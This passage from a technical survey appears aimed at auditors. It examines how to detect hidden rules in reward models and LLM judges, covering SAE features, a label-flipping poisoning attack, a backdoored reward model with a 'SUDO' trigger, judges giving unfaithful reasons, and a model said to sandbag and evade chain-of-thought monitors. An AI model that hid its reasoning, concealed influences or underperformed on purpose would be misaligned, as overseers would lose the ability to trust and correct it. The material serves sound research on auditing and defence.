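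On 300 poems, selecting comments with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the gap as N grew, while selecting with the penalised reward narrowed it. This is good evidence that the penalty works on a task close to the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems, with the same statements of liking and disliking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty would work in reinforcement learning, which searches much harder than picking the best of 32 and might produce flattery that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and they leave the penalty's effect on response quality to future work.

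Their smaller experiment on another reward model, Starling-RM, is more useful to an auditor because it shows that a successful probe does not prove a sycophancy bias. Selecting with the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further, so a probe could pick up sycophancy in a model whose reward did not favour it.

The penalty also does not change the reward model's own computation. If the probe read the final vector $h$, then $S = v\cdot h + c$ and the new reward would be $(w-\lambda v)\cdot h$ plus a constant, which is a different reward head on the same trunk. With a probe at layer 16, the penalty is computed without the later layers, while the original reward still uses them as before. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) similarly freezes the reward model and adds a learned linear correction, but computes it from SAE features instead of raw activations.

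### Why the auditor has to name the property

A probe finds only what its labels describe, because each training step changes its direction $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_j \big(y_j - \sigma(v\cdot h_j + c)\big)\,h_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest. Anything that varies independently of the labels averages out of this sum. If none of the 398 sycophancy examples contains the lamplighter phrase, the probe will have no reason to respond to it.

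Some researchers have tried to find influences without naming them in advance, by working from the data or the judge's choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies SAEs to preference datasets to extract features without predefined hypotheses, and separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its annotators expressed. For chat-model judges, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compare ways to extract, from text embeddings, concepts that might explain a judge's preferences. They argue that earlier work tested a small, predefined set of biases and missed unknown influences. These methods can't find a rule that no example triggers, so an auditor might want to look at the weights as well.

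### How much reward a feature is worth

Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on the vectors $h$ that the reward head reads. Replacing $h$ in the reward formula with the SAE's sum of features, plus a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, gives

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) \;+\; (w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b) \;+\; w\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The middle bracket is the same for every response. Feature $i$ contributes its strength $f_i$ times its alignment with the reward, $w\cdot d_i$. If a feature for the lamplighter phrase fires at strength 2 with alignment 1.5, it adds three points. This split also avoids the normalisation problem that affected Nadaf's attributions, because $h$ is already normalised.

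The error term is a weakness because SAE training minimises the total length of $\varepsilon$, but only the part of $\varepsilon$ along $w$ affects the reward. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the SAE can reconstruct most of the vector well and still have a large error along $w$. The auditor can at least measure $w\cdot\varepsilon$ on real responses to see how much of the reward the features fail to explain.

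The alignment means much less when the SAE reads a middle layer. Write the rest of the network, including the head, as a function $F$, so that $r = F(h_\ell)$ for the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ (leaving aside the other token positions). Adding a small amount $\delta$ of feature $i$ changes the reward by about

$$\delta\;\nabla F(h_\ell)\cdot d_i .$$

At the last layer, the gradient $\nabla F$ is $w$ for every input. At earlier layers, the gradient depends on the input, and $w\cdot d_i$ measures only the feature's direct effect on the head through the residual stream, leaving out its effects through later layers.

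Suppose a reward model's activation vector has two entries, the reward head has weights $w = (1,0)$, and a feature has direction $d = (0,1)$. A later MLP adds 3 to the first entry whenever the second exceeds 0.5. The feature looks irrelevant because $w\cdot d = 0$, but firing at strength 1 raises the reward by 3. On a text without the feature, the gradient along $d$ is also zero, because a small increase in the second entry doesn't reach the threshold. The auditor finds the effect only by switching the feature fully on and running the rest of the network.

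In Nadaf's measurements, the difference between good and bad answers along $w$ appeared only around layer 29 of Skywork's 32, so at layer 16 of such a model, $w\cdot d$ would be a poor guide to what eventually reaches the head. By the last layer, however, the network may already have turned "contains the phrase" into something like "good answer", and the SAE may then have one feature for both the rule and honest judgements of quality. An auditor may have to choose between middle-layer features that still describe the text and last-layer features whose alignment can be read directly.

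### Early attempts

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, after reinforcement learning had tuned them to a known reward. In one experiment, the reward came from a table that gave each word a value, such as 4 for "happy" and −3 for "sad". In another, it came from a sentiment classifier applied to film reviews. They trained two SAEs of different sizes on each chosen layer, kept the features that both had learned, and asked GPT-4 to describe them.

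In the 70-million-parameter model, 21 of 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films after tuning on film reviews, compared with 13 of 50 before. Marks and colleagues concluded that this did not give a clear picture of the learned reward. They also suspected that GPT-4 described features as film-related partly because every text it was given was a film review. The models were tuned policies without a reward head, so nobody could compute $w\cdot d$ for them.

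In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using SAEs with 32,000 features at each of six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20. For the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward gaps, they used attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

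Some results showed flaws in the reward model, such as penalising web addresses and the phrase "I don't know". Removing the feature for that phrase raised one preferred answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's reward unchanged. An answer giving the capital of France scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added to it, and an answer conceding that the user was right also scored well. Smith and Brinkmann combined such phrases by hand into a response that the model overrated. This is better evidence than a description of a feature, because they drew the prediction from the model's internals and tested it on ordinary text.

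But the features explained only part of the effect. When they removed the features for web addresses or thanks, a gap in reward remained, and features for famous names and films led to no successful test. The SAEs for later layers were also less interpretable and reconstructed the activations less well. One possible reason they give is that late activations, especially in a reward model, are not sparse sums of features. That would undermine the method in the late layers, where $w\cdot d$ is easiest to use.

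Readers of the post asked whether the SAEs had been necessary. One reader counted strings in the training data and found 940 cases where only the rejected response contained a web address, against 199 where only the preferred response did, so anyone could have guessed the bias from that count. Smith replied that features help isolate an effect once there is a hypothesis, but that without one, the method as implemented was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset.

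### SAFER and the flipped labels

In *SAFER* (2026, first posted in 2025), Shi, Xie and colleagues used SAE features to find the training pairs that matter most for safety. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each model's layers, using general web text first and then the preference data.

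To rank the features, they added up each feature's activation over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and over all rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ across features and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read the texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept 32 features with the highest rating. The top one, with a score of 0.59 in size, responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

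This formula contains neither the reward nor $w$. It measures how a feature varies with the labels people gave, so a feature could rank highly even if it had no effect on the reward. Shi and colleagues also ran a small causal check on one feature, which responds to refusals and warnings about harm. When they multiplied its activation by five, the scores of 20 chosen safety responses rose by 1.04 on average, while those of 20 chosen chat responses rose by 0.02. This supports a causal role for that feature, but not for the other 31.

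Next, they gave every pair a safety score. For each response, they added up the activations of features associated with safe responses, subtracted the activations of features associated with unsafe ones, and divided by the response's length. The pair's score is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, so that the unsafe response was labeled as preferred, and trained new reward models on the changed data. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

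| Labels flipped | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, chosen using the features lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points and barely changed its chat accuracy. Random flips barely affected safety even at 5%. Flipping the 5% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 77.7, but it also lowered chat accuracy to 57.5, which anyone running an ordinary benchmark would notice. Choosing pairs with GPT-4o-mini was an even less effective attack, leaving safety at 91.9 and lowering chat to 76.8. Selection by features therefore targeted safety-relevant pairs more precisely than the alternatives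 did.

The team also tried removing the lowest-scoring pairs instead of flipping the labels of the highest-scoring ones. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. These gains are small. Randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels, which should if anything lower accuracy, raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points, so changes of about a point can come from retraining alone.

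An auditor needs to know whether the method can find tampering done by someone else. Shi and colleagues report no blind test of this. They chose which labels to flip and measured the damage, which tests how useful the features are to an attacker.

A detection test would be simple to set up but could be too easy to pass. Flipping a pair's label swaps its chosen and rejected responses, so its safety score changes sign. For example, a pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a man's credit card details has a score of 5.88. If the same features are used after flipping, its score becomes −5.88, among the lowest in the data. The removal method would then discard the pairs that the attack had flipped, but only because attacker and defender used the same score.

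Adding the lamplighter phrase to chosen responses would be a better test. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, so it would hardly change any pair's safety score. The underlying ranking by $s_i$ might still detect it, because a feature that fires only on chosen responses gets a positive score. But $C$ pulls the scores of rare features towards zero. If the feature's total activation were a tenth of $C$, its score could not exceed 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, compared with 0.59 for the top safety feature. GPT-4o would then probably rate the feature low for safety relevance, and the filter would remove it.

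### Reward models rebuilt on features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, starts from a Llama-3 language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. They trained an SAE at its middle layer on 50 million sequences of web text, threw away every later layer, and attached a linear head to the SAE's features. The reward is

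$$r = \sum_i z_i\,w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a feature's strength and $w_i$ its weight in the new head. With the 8-billion-parameter model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active on any response. Nothing comes between the features and the reward, so the problem of later layers disappears. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM outperforms conventional reward models, so on their account this design doesn't cost accuracy.

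An auditor can list the features behind a score and change a feature's weight without affecting responses on which that feature is inactive. The auditor must still judge what each feature represents. For example, one feature with a positive weight has a GPT-4o description that mentions calculations and programming, but two of the three texts shown for it contain boxed final answers, the usual format for solutions in maths datasets. The weight might therefore reward either mathematical competence or the boxed format.

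Reward training froze the SAE's encoder but changed the layers below it, so a feature may no longer respond to what it did originally. Zhang and colleagues describe the features after reward training, which helps capture their common uses. But the lower layers could have learned to activate an "ethics" feature whenever the lamplighter phrase appears. The auditor would then see a high reward for ethics, much as ArmoRM's breakdown could show a high reward for helpfulness.

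SARM is also a new reward model, so inspecting it doesn't audit an existing one. If a company trained a SARM on the same preference data as the reward model it already uses, the SARM might reproduce a rule that came from that data, and finding the rule would be a useful warning. But the SARM wouldn't contain a rule that came from the old model's starting weights or from later tampering, so a clean result would be falsely reassuring. *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, also builds a preference model from SAE features, with the aim of training reward models when data and computing power are limited. It has the same limitation for auditing an existing model.

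### Features that never fire

Inspecting features may have an advantage over any behavioural test, because an auditor can calculate $w\cdot d_i$ even for a feature that never activates on the test texts. The calculation uses only the weights of the reward model and the SAE. Sorting these dormant features by alignment would list things that the reward model would reward if they ever appeared.

This works only if the SAE learned a feature for the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one text per million and the SAE trained on 500,000 texts. The chance that none of them contained it is

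$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{500{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

The chance of exactly one occurrence is a further 30%, but one is unlikely to be enough for the SAE to learn a feature for the trigger, because a feature that helps to rebuild a single text barely reduces the SAE's average error. The chance of two or more is only 9%. The auditor would need about three million texts for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and 100 million to expect a hundred examples.

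A larger corpus helps with rare triggers, but not with a phrase that an attacker invented and that appears nowhere on the web. To learn such a phrase, the SAE would need to train on the reward model's own preference data, as Shi and colleagues did in their second stage. If an attacker had added the phrase to 0.5% of the pairs in that study, it would have appeared about 500 times in the SAE's training data. An auditor with access to the preference data could train an SAE on it or search it directly for odd phrases, but an auditor who has only downloaded the weights can do neither.

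Even when the feature exists, the auditor has to recognise it, and the test set has no texts that activate a dormant feature, though the SAE's training corpus may contain a few. Zhang and colleagues could not describe all of SARM's features, partly because some rarely activated and partly because their dataset for descriptions was limited.

High alignment with $w$ can also be a coincidence. The smaller model in *SAFER* has 2,048 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with $w$. Among 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine would be around 0.09. If many of the SAE's features are dead after training, some of them will rank among the most aligned. A feature the reward model depends on could have a cosine well above 0.09, or one no higher than those of dead features if it is weakly aligned but fires strongly.

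In SARM, the training process gives an extra clue. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the gradient for a feature's weight on one pair is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(z_i^{c} - z_i^{r}\big).$$

If a feature never fires during reward training, its weight gets zero gradient and stays at its initial value, apart from any weight decay. If a feature doesn't fire in the auditor's tests but its weight changed a lot during training, something in the training data must have activated it. The auditor would need a copy of the initial weights to measure that change.

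For an ordinary reward model with an SAE at a middle layer, $w\cdot d$ is not enough, as the two-entry example showed. The auditor would have to switch on each dormant feature and measure the reward. Shi and colleagues multiplied the refusal feature's activation, but a dormant feature's activation is zero, so the auditor must add a chosen amount of $d_i$ instead. Testing 16,384 features on 100 texts each takes about 1.6 million partial runs, which is feasible for a small model. But a feature that has never fired has no natural strength to use, so the usual risk of steering too hard is difficult to avoid.

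A policy in training might produce the missing texts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes monitoring suspicious SAE features while a policy learns from the reward. If the policy happened to produce the lamplighter phrase, the dormant feature would fire, and the auditor would have examples to read.

### Whether SAEs beat simpler probes

If SAE features separate concepts more cleanly than raw activations do, they should make better inputs for a classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether adding probes trained on SAE features would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data and reported its performance on separate test data.

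The SAE probes were the chosen method for 14 of the 113 tasks in normal conditions, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. They also gave no average benefit when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They often generalised worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did much worse on French translations of the texts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

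Some apparent successes of SAEs disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines. For example, an SAE feature revealed that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary logistic regression by looking at the words it responded to most. They don't dismiss SAEs altogether, because an SAE probe breaks down into several separate features, whereas an ordinary probe gives one combined direction, and because performance on labelled tasks is only a proxy for usefulness.

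*Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't cite that study, but its results, which come from reward models, suggest the opposite. The researchers changed inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better, and kept the cases where the reward model's preference switched. They paraphrased some inputs and added a sentence to others, such as a warning that the better answer might be harmful. For one model, Poisoned-Reward-7B, they also used a real hidden rule. Ten percent of its training examples were poisoned, and adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt makes it prefer the worse response.

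They trained a small neural network to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones, using either raw activations or SAE features from layer 12. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the accuracies for Poisoned-Reward-7B were as follows.

| Change to the input | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51.4% | 92.7% |
| Added sentence | 73.6% | 98.2% |
| "SUDO" trigger | 54.3% | 92.7% |

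Chance is about 50%, so the raw activations were almost useless for detecting the trigger here. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, the gap was much smaller (88.7% against 99.3%).

The SAE features also had a causal effect. Suppressing the features that the trigger raised most during scoring restored the correct preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs, and 95.6% of ordinary pairs kept theirs. The same kind of intervention on raw activations restored the correct preference in 0.8% of triggered pairs. The team trained its SAEs on the harmlessness data. If that text didn't contain the trigger, the trigger must have acted through features learned from other text. An SAE could then help expose a rule without having a feature for the trigger itself, but somebody would still have to supply the trigger.

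Averaging may partly explain the size of the gap. The researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of a response, and an SAE sets weak activations to zero before that average. Suppose one token in a 200-token response produces a spike of 10 along some direction, while random variation adds or subtracts about 1 at every token. In the raw average, the spike shrinks to 0.05 and the random variation to about 0.07, so the spike is hard to see. If the SAE sets everything below 5 to zero, the variation disappears and the 0.05 stands out. In that case, the benefit comes from thresholding each token, which a probe could do without an SAE.

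Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar effect. SAE probes that combined information from all tokens outperformed ordinary probes that saw only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that its advantage holds against additional baselines. An attention-based probe would be the most informative baseline for that comparison.

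The two studies disagree about the classifiers, but both gave them labelled examples. The detector for "SUDO" learned from pairs with and without the trigger, and the suppression method found its features by comparing the same two groups. An auditor facing an unknown rule has only examples without the trigger. A fairer test would give an auditor Poisoned-Reward-7B and its SAE, withhold the trigger, and check whether the auditor can discover that the model has one. So far, blind audits that test SAEs this way have mostly used chat models with planted objectives.

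## Whether a judge's written reasons show what moved its verdict

Unlike a reward model, a chat-model judge can explain its verdict in words. If a judge favoured answers containing the lamplighter phrase, it might write that down, and an auditor who had never heard of the phrase would learn the rule by reading the explanation. This works only if the explanation matches what moved the verdict, which depends partly on whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict.

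A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Let $x$ be the prompt with both answers, $t$ the judge's written reasons and $v$ its verdict. If the reasons come first,

$$P(t,v\mid x) = P(t\mid x)\,P(v\mid x,t),$$

so the reasons can shape the verdict. If the verdict comes first,

$$P(v,t\mid x) = P(v\mid x)\,P(t\mid x,v),$$

and the verdict would be the same if the judge had stopped writing straight after it. A justification written afterwards can report a cause but can't be one. Reasoning written beforehand can be a cause, though it needn't be, since a judge may write three paragraphs and then give the verdict it would have given anyway.

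### False labels on pairs of answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges' written reasons reveal an influence that the researchers had planted. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to everyday questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They picked the better item in each pair and gave a brief reason. The prompt attached a false label to each item, stating who had written it (a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025). The judges then compared the same pairs again, in the same order, with the labels swapped.

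The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs for which swapping the labels flips the verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of justifications that explicitly mention the label as a reason for the verdict.

Suppose a judge compares two correct answers about the boiling point of water on Everest. One is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level." The other is "Roughly 70 °C, since thin air presses less on the water and it boils sooner." When the first is labelled 2025 and the second 1950, the judge picks the first "because it gives a figure for the pressure". When the labels are swapped, it picks the second "because it explains the mechanism more plainly". This pair counts as one shift out of one. Neither justification mentions the date, so acknowledgment is zero out of two. Both justifications describe the answers accurately, and a reader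 who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

Although the paper defines the shift rate as a count of flips, the reported figures are differences between two selection rates:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first} \mid \text{old, new}).$$

The Everest pair contributes $1 - 0 = 1$. If another pair flipped towards the older label, it would contribute $-1$, and the reported shift would be zero even though both verdicts had changed. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 times out of 100 when it carried the newer date and 42 times when it carried the older one. The reported shift is 30 points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have flipped.

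The table gives the shifts in percentage points towards the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert / unknown | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human / unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human / language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model / unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

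Acknowledgment was exactly zero for every judge, dataset and label. The justifications cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

The larger shifts are convincing. Even if 86 verdicts flipped in GPT-4o's date test, 58 towards the newer label and 28 away from it, chance would produce a split that uneven fewer than one time in 400. The small shifts are much weaker evidence. A net shift of four points could come from four flips in the same direction, which chance would produce one time in eight. Marioriyad and colleagues infer a full ranking of experts, humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order, but the lower steps of the ranking rest partly on shifts this small.

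Some labels are arguably relevant, since an expert's answer to a science question is more likely to be right and a 1950 answer may be out of date. That might justify the shift in verdict, but it makes leaving the label out of the written reasons harder to justify, because a judge with a good reason for preferring the newer answer could have stated it.

The prompt partly explains the omission. It specifies an output with two fields, the selected response and then the reason. If the judges filled in the fields in that order, they chose a response before they wrote the justification. The zero result is therefore evidence about justifications written after a verdict, and does not show what these judges would have written if they had reasoned first.

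### More judges and some acknowledgment

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It kept the same two datasets, with 100 pairs from each, and the same output format, in which the judge gives its choice before its reason. Several of GPT-4o's figures exactly match those in the earlier paper, so the follow-up may not be an independent replication for that judge.

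Despite the title, some judges mentioned the labels. The table shows the results for dates and education. Shifts are in percentage points towards the label with the newer date or more education, and acknowledgment is the percentage of justifications that mention the label.

| Judge | Date shift, stories | Date acknowledged, stories | Date acknowledged, ELI5 | Education shift, stories | Education acknowledged, stories | Education acknowledged, ELI5 |
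|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 46 | 35 | 6.5 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 57 | 74 | 13 | 76 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 | 7 |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the label when grading factual answers (ELI5) but rarely when grading stories (LitBench), even though it still moved their verdicts there. An auditor who extrapolated from Qwen's acknowledgment rate on ELI5 would have badly overestimated its rate on LitBench. When the stories carried education labels, Qwen's verdict must have flipped on at least 74 of 100 pairs, yet Qwen mentioned the label in only 13% of its justifications, or about 26 of 200. Even if every mention fell on a different flipped pair, 48 of those pairs would have no mention in either justification.

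Author age also shifted verdicts, by 29 points for Claude-3-Haiku on stories, and no judge mentioned age in its justifications on that dataset. Gender had little effect, with shifts from −6 to +4 points, and no justification mentioned it on either dataset. Marioriyad and colleagues treat the gender shifts as showing no systematic preference. Yet part of their claimed ranking of source labels on ELI5 rests on shifts of six or seven points, about the size of the largest gender shift. The source shifts do consistently go in the same direction, which is some evidence for the ranking.

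For ethnicity, the mismatch was reversed. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen's justifications and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the label, but the shifts were −3 points and zero. A judge's stated reasons can therefore omit an influence or name something that made no overall difference. The metric counts any explicit reference to the label, so it might include justifications that mentioned the label only to dismiss it.

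This also shows that a high acknowledgment rate isn't good in itself. A judge that ignores the labels has no reason to mention them, and one whose verdict depends on them in 30 of 100 pairs should mention them in about 30% of pairs. A better measure would be how often the judge mentions the label in pairs where the label changed the verdict.

### A test of cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set a stricter standard, which they call cue invariance. Hold the texts $X$ fixed and change only an irrelevant cue $C$, such as a label. A judge is cue-invariant if its ranking $r$ has the same distribution either way,

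$$P(r\mid X,C)=P(r\mid X),$$

and if measurable properties of its explanation also stay the same on average.

Most of their experiments used pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither was meant to be better. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties. Five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs, first without labels and then with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the document. In other conditions, the researchers reversed the labels or replaced them with uninformative badges.

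Tapwal and colleagues also compared three prompts. The baseline prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured prompt adds four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Its printed template asks for the verdict first, as the baseline does, although they describe it as collecting notes and scores before the verdict. Only the third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, clearly puts evidence first. The judge writes notes with quotations on each criterion, can't edit them afterwards, and then scores and ranks the summaries using only the notes.

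Gemma-2-9B's verdicts were as follows, with each cell showing ties, wins for candidate 1 and wins for candidate 2.

| Labels | Baseline | Structured | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 540 / 460 | 840 / 97 / 63 | 937 / 34 / 29 |
| Original | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 925 / 39 / 36 |
| Reversed | 0 / 800 / 200 | 210 / 683 / 107 | 923 / 39 / 38 |
| Uninformative | 0 / 960 / 40 | 240 / 540 / 220 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

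Labels clearly changed the verdicts under the baseline and structured prompts, but it is less clear that the judges were responding to the labels' content. Reversing the labels changed almost nothing for Gemma under the structured prompt, although it should have moved the verdicts to candidate 2 if Gemma preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose candidate 1 in all 1,000 baseline comparisons under both labellings. The presence of labels, whatever their content, may have pushed the judges towards the first candidate. The paper also describes the favoured candidate under reversed labels in two incompatible ways, so reporting errors may explain part of the pattern.

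The paper reports that, for pairs whose verdict stayed the same, labels changed the judge's explanations by an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, where distance is $(1-\cos)/2$ between two text embeddings. That would require an average cosine of about −0.5 or lower, which is hard to believe for two short explanations of the same pair. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

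Verdicts barely moved under Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge writes the evidence first, but this may not mean that the remedy works. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, and a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will look stable. The paper includes clearly unequal pairs but doesn't specify which prompt produced those results. The protocol also adds extra turns and forbids edits, so the order of writing isn't the only difference. The result supports asking for evidence first, but it doesn't show that the notes record everything that moved the verdict.

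### What reasoning models disclose

Reasoning written before the final output has been studied more in models that answer questions than in models that grade. The usual experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, keeps the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate is therefore calculated only over cases where the hint had an effect, which is a better denominator than the label studies have.

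*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the widest test of this kind, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with six types of hint, including appeals to agree with a suggested answer, metadata, and information the model shouldn't have used. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models disclosed the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Models disclosed sycophancy hints 53.9% of the time and consistency hints 35.5% of the time.

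An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young follows, found lower disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are only roughly comparable because they depend on how disclosure is classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

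A keyword search found acknowledgment of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress mention of it in the answer. But final answers to multiple-choice questions may omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an auditor who sees only a judge's final explanation may miss an influence that its reasoning mentions.

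These rates probably overstate how often a judge would disclose a hidden objective. The model can point to a hint in the prompt, or to the lamplighter phrase in the answer under review. But a judge that favours its own model family may be responding to many small features of style, and might be unable to name what they have in common. Young also cites a more worrying result from Chen and colleagues. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model disclosed this in less than 2% of cases.

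### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

An auditor may not need a complete account of the verdict. Young recounts Baker and colleagues' argument that partly unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor, which is usually another model that reads the text and flags suspicious cases. The text only has to differ often enough between good and bad behaviour.

OpenAI measures this by multiplying the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags 80% of bad cases and leaves alone 90% of harmless ones scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$.

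By this standard, OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with Astra in September. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from such instructed tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But it also concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

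The tests without an instruction to evade are more relevant to an ordinary judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of similar length. It didn't close on a set of health questions in which the researchers had planted a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning presented a seemingly independent argument for them. A judge with a hidden preference could produce the same kind of reasoning.

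On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted opinion more often than its predecessor's did. This complicates Young's finding that the thinking text was much more candid than the answers. An auditor should read both when both are available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra for the system card, did not consistently receive the reasoning summaries that outside users are meant to get, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber runs.

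Models can also do more without writing anything down. AISI estimated that Astra, with no written reasoning, solves about half of the maths problems that take a skilled person 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested a broader set of tasks and puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra came close to the ceiling of that test.

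OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is more reassuring about long, complicated schemes than about judges. Comparing two short answers takes a person a minute or two, so a model like Astra could probably do it without written reasoning. The judge could then choose the Everest answer for one reason and write about another.

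The network's design may make this more common. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until models reason in a form nobody can read.

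### What an auditor can learn by reading

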